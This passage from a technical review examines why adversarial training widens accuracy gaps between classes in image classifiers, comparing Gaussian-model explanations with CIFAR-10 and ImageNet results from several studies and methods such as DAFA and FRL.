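In the model with unequal spread, training only shifts the boundary between the two class centres, so it can't raise the clean error of both classes. In measurements, clean error rose for both classes even in pairs of similar classes, such as "car" and "truck" or "cat" and "dog". The ten-class results are weaker evidence against the model, because "car" images could have been misclassified as something other than the hard classes.

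A rough calculation for "cat" and "dog" shows the size of the mismatch between predicted and measured errors. Suppose the network confused these classes only with each other. Their clean errors after standard training, 11.3% for "cat" and 10.0% for "dog", would then imply a spread ratio of 1.09 and centres 2.60 "dog" standard deviations apart. Moving the boundary until the clean error on "cat" reached 34.8%, its measured value after adversarial training, would cut the error on "dog" to 1.5%, but it was measured at 26.9%. Matching both errors would require the distance between the centres, measured perpendicular to the boundary, to shrink from 2.60 to 1.04.

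Adversarial training can lower accuracy on both classes by making the classifier rely less on fragile features, which small perturbations can easily change. Hu and colleagues proved that when the classes have equal frequency and covariance, adversarial training raises both classes' error on unperturbed inputs whenever it changes the classifier's direction. Adding fragile features to the model in which the classes have unequal spread combines this effect with the shift in the decision boundary.

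In an invented example, the compact class has a standard deviation of 1 in every feature and the spread class has 1.5. One strong feature has class means of −1.5 and +1.5, and each of 28 weak features has class means of −0.25 and +0.25. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 in both training and testing, which is enough to cancel every weak feature. The middle row of the table shows a classifier that uses only the strong feature and whose boundary maximizes clean accuracy. All figures are calculated directly.

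| Classifier | Clean error, compact (%) | Clean error, spread (%) | Robust error, compact (%) | Robust error, spread (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.0 | 6.7 | 64.6 | 46.7 |
| Strong feature only | 8.1 | 14.3 | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.6 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 27.1 |

Dropping the weak features roughly doubles the clean error of both classes. Moving the boundary then reverses part of that increase for the compact class but raises the spread class's error further, so the clean gap grows from 2.7 points to 11.7. Adversarial training lowers robust error in both classes, but by less in the spread class. All these changes go in the same direction as those on CIFAR-10.

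This agreement only weakly supports the combined model, because the model could also produce many other patterns with a suitable choice of feature strengths. Limited data, which the theorems of Xu and colleagues leave out, could also raise clean error in every class. The direction of the changes doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

The model with unequal spread makes another doubtful prediction about attacks on a standard classifier. In the earlier worked example, the compact class had become the worse one by the time the average error reached about 39%. Benz and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10 with a mild attack that left 59.5% accuracy, a 40.5% error, and "cat", the hardest class on clean images, was still the weakest.

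### Which class does worst

Theories that start from an existing difference between classes imply that adversarial training makes the hard classes harder, and experiments support this. In the 2021 figures, the class rankings by clean error before and after adversarial training have a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). Benz and colleagues found similar class profiles in a standard and a robust ResNet50 on ImageNet. Across five robust ImageNet networks, the cosine similarity between profiles was above 0.92.

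Tian and colleagues tested four training methods on CIFAR-10 against five attacks. In all 20 combinations, "car" was the most robust class and "cat" the least. A later audit by Shah and colleagues also found "cat" weakest in most models. Every theory that traces the gap to a fixed property of the classes would predict this consistency, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

To find out which property matters, Lee and colleagues compared each CIFAR-10 class's robust accuracy with its distance from other classes and with its variance, both measured in the features of a network trained with TRADES. A class's distance was the average distance from its centre to the other nine centres, and its variance was the average squared distance of its feature vectors from its centre. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, a faster attack related to AutoAttack.

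Classes farther from the others tended to be more robust, while variance showed no visible relationship with robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues concluded that distance affects a class's difficulty under attack more than variance does.

Ten classes are too few to establish this. With ten points, a measured correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. A measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6, so the result for variance can't rule out a substantial effect.

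The ten classes also fall into two groups, six animals and four vehicles. Each animal class has five other animals nearby and four vehicles far away, while each vehicle class has three other vehicles nearby and six animals far away. This alone gives vehicles a larger average distance from other classes. Vehicles are also more robust, so average distance would correlate with robustness even if distance had no effect within either group. Having more close neighbours might cause the animals' errors, but another difference between animals and vehicles could produce the same correlation.

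Lee and colleagues added up the variance of all 512 features, which isn't quite the spread in the Gaussian model either. The model's errors depend only on variation in the direction that crosses the boundary, relative to the distance between the classes. Zhu and colleagues did find more spread-out features in the less accurate of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though after standard rather than adversarial training.

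Confusion between classes supports the distance account more directly. Benz and colleagues found that "cat" and "dog" were the least accurate CIFAR-10 classes and were often confused with each other, with cats mistaken for dogs about as often as the reverse. On CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 broader categories, their network often confused different kinds of people but almost never mistook a person for a reptile.

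Benz and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features determine which classes are weak. They trained one ResNet18 on a dataset containing mainly robust features and another on a dataset containing mainly non-robust ones. Accuracy was uneven across classes in both networks, so Benz and colleagues concluded that the robustness of the features has little influence on which classes are weak. However, the theory of lost features depends on how much accuracy each class loses when a network that could use both kinds of feature has to give up the non-robust ones, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

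### Changing a neighbour's training

If a close neighbour causes many of a class's errors, removing that neighbour should make the class more robust. Tian and colleagues found 200 "cat" test images that an attack made the network classify as "dog". When they retrained the network without any dog images, 119 of the 200 withstood the attack. The attack still succeeded on the other 81, so many images near the boundary with "dog" could also be pushed into another class.

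In a less drastic experiment, Tian and colleagues kept the dog images but reduced the weight that TRADES gave to robustness on them from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on "cat" and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on "dog". The boundary between the two classes apparently moved towards "dog", as a Gaussian model would predict.

They also made groups of MNIST digits more similar by giving them the same background colour. After adversarial training, attacks made the network confuse digits that shared a background, while after standard training the backgrounds hardly affected accuracy. The digits' shapes had not changed, so the backgrounds must have caused the confusions. Replacing the backgrounds of "cat" test images with plain white raised robust accuracy on them from 26.2% to 40.3% without retraining, so part of that class's weakness comes from what surrounds the animal.

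The training method *DAFA* trains normally for 70 epochs. It then compares the classes in pairs and shifts weight from the easier class of each pair to the harder one. The shift is larger if the network often assigns the easier class's label to attacked images of the harder class. The new weights scale both the loss on clean images and the perturbation budget.

Lee and colleagues compared *DAFA* with FRL (fair robust learning), Xu and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to classes with high error regardless of their neighbours. In the main comparison, they trained *DAFA* from scratch but fine-tuned an existing robust network for FRL. They also ran a comparison in which both methods fine-tuned the same starting model.

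| Training | Worst-class clean accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, from scratch | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| *DAFA*, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.1 | 30.5 |
| TRADES, before fine-tuning | 65.2 | 48.8 | 20.5 |
| FRL, fine-tuned | 71.9 | 44.7 | 25.8 |
| *DAFA*, fine-tuned | 63.2 | 48.0 | 29.1 |

Starting from the same model, *DAFA* raised worst-class robust accuracy more than FRL did and lowered average accuracy much less. If the same class was worst throughout, the other nine classes together lost about 1.9 points for each point that class gained with *DAFA*, and about 8.7 points with FRL. This fits the argument that moving a weak class's nearest boundary helps that class with the least loss of accuracy in the others.

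The comparison between FRL and DAFA doesn't show that similar classes caused the low accuracy on "cat". Giving "cat" more weight would move the boundary in its favour even if its errors came from a large spread in its examples or from having too few of them. The two methods also differ in more than which classes they weaken. FRL controls clean error and boundary error separately, and DAFA takes each class's difficulty into account. A cleaner test would give "cat" the same extra weight in two networks, taking it mainly from similar classes in one and equally from all nine remaining classes in the other.

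Most of the gain came from changing the loss weights. This change alone raised worst-class robust accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 23.6% for unequal budgets alone. The result barely depended on how Lee and colleagues measured similarity. When they used the similarity of the network's features instead of its label probabilities, worst-class robust accuracy was 29.6%.

The benefit was less clear on clean images, where *DAFA* lowered worst-class accuracy by 2.0 points in the fine-tuned comparison while FRL raised it by 6.7. Favouring a class over its neighbours therefore worked better on the robust gap than on the clean gap. This matches the earlier three-class model, in which closeness between classes widened the robust gap but left clean errors unchanged.

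### Would any loss of accuracy widen the gap?

Adversarial training might widen the clean gap simply because it lowers accuracy and the extra errors fall mostly on classes that were already hard. Lee and colleagues' tests of TRADES give this explanation some support. They raised the weight on robustness from 1 to 9, which lowered average clean accuracy. The next table converts their accuracies into errors and gives the ratio between them.

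| Weight on robustness | Average clean error (%) | Worst-class clean error (%) | Worst class ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 29.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 18.0 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 20.1 | 37.0 | 1.8 |

The worst class's error stayed at about twice the average error, though the ratio fell slightly. The ratio is similar in the 2021 figures, at 2.0 after standard training and 2.1 after PGD training. A stronger emphasis on robustness therefore raised the worst class's clean error roughly in proportion to the average.

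But hard classes don't always lose the most when overall accuracy falls. Benz and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10 images altered by noise, blur, frost and other natural corruptions. Under most of these, "dog" replaced "cat" as the weakest class. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was far higher for "frog" than for any other class, partly because the network labelled many noisy images of other things as frogs. These experiments changed the test images, not the training, so they don't show how adversarial training affects each class.

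Some changes in training lower accuracy on particular classes even as they raise average accuracy. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, which show the network only part of each picture. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but reduced accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 runs, so chance in a single run can't explain the drops.

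Balestriero and colleagues attribute part of the effect to cropping, because a small part of an object may still match its label in some classes but look like something else in others. They also found uneven effects from weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, although neither method alters the images. Uneven effects on classes therefore don't require an attacker or a fall in average accuracy.

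In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that ambiguous labels exaggerate these losses. Some ImageNet pictures contain several objects or fit more than one class. For the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, accuracy fell by 5 points when only the original label counted as correct, but by 1 point when any plausible label did. When any plausible label counted, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping.

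The remaining losses often involved similar or related classes. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Earlier work had removed strong augmentation from the harmed classes, but this didn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted augmentation for the classes that the network was wrongly predicting, and accuracy on the harmed group rose by 2.5 points.

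This closely resembles the experiment in which Tian and colleagues weakened training on "dog" to help "cat". Cropping and adversarial perturbation can both make training examples of one class look more like another class. The network then learns to assign a wider range of inputs to the first class, at the expense of the second. Interactions between neighbouring classes could therefore be a general effect of altering training images, whether adversarially or in other ways.

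A direct test of the lower-accuracy explanation would compare an adversarially trained network with a standard one of equal average clean accuracy. Researchers could weaken the standard network by training it on fewer images or stopping its training early. If the two networks had equally large class gaps on clean images, the attack would add nothing to the gap beyond the effect of lower accuracy. None of the studies described so far makes this comparison.

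### The size of the gap

None of these studies fits a Gaussian model to a real network's features and uses it to predict the class gap in percentage points. Such a model would have to account for large differences between datasets. Tian and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst classes twice, using clean accuracy after standard training and robust accuracy after adversarial training. The two gaps were 5.5 and 37.1 points on SVHN, 10.8 and 52.8 on CIFAR-10, and 68 and 78 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap had less room to grow because it can't exceed 100 points.

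As a rough check, the table converts the published 2021 CIFAR-10 error rates into margins, measured in standard deviations. The first numeric column shows how much clean margin each class lost when PGD training replaced standard training, and the second shows how much more it lost under attack.

| Class | Margin lost through adversarial training | Further margin lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.82 | 1.33 |
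| dog | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| bird | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| deer | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| horse | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| frog | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| truck | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| plane | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| ship | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| car | 0.55 | 1.14 |

The classes lose fairly similar amounts of margin under attack, 1.21 standard deviations on average. Subtracting that average from every class's clean margin predicts the ten robust errors to within 3.5 points on average. The predicted robust gap between "cat" and "car" is 42.6 points, and the measured gap is 48.4. The prediction is furthest off for "deer", with a robust error of 65.3% against a measured 74.7%. The average loss was calculated from the same robust errors, so this describes the data and is not an independent prediction. Still, if every class loses the same margin, the clean gap accounts for most of the robust gap.

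The same column is evidence against unequal spread as the main cause. That model predicts that the hard classes lose less margin under attack than the others. But the hard classes ("bird", "cat", "deer", "dog" and "frog") lost slightly more, an average of 1.25 standard deviations compared with 1.17 for the other five.

The losses from adversarial training itself are more uneven. If every class had lost the average of 0.56 standard deviations, the clean accuracy gap between "cat" and "car" would have reached 19.6 points, but the measured gap was 28.7. "Cat", "dog", "bird" and "deer" all lost more than the average, as they would if similar animals depended heavily on fragile features. "Horse" and "frog" lost less than the average, which doesn't fit this explanation.

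By this measure, a general loss of accuracy explains about two-thirds of the clean gap between "cat" and "car". It explains nearly all of the gap if every class's error is multiplied by the same factor, as in the earlier calculation. The strength of this explanation therefore depends on whether an equal loss for every class means the same percentage increase in errors or the same reduction in margin.

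These margins are approximate. They are calculated as if each class were a bell curve with one flat boundary, but a CIFAR-10 class can border up to nine others. They also come from single training runs with 1,000 test images per class, so the first column has a sampling error of up to about 0.1. To make a real prediction, researchers would need to measure each class's spread across its boundaries and how far attacks move its images in one network, then use those measurements to forecast the class errors of another network.
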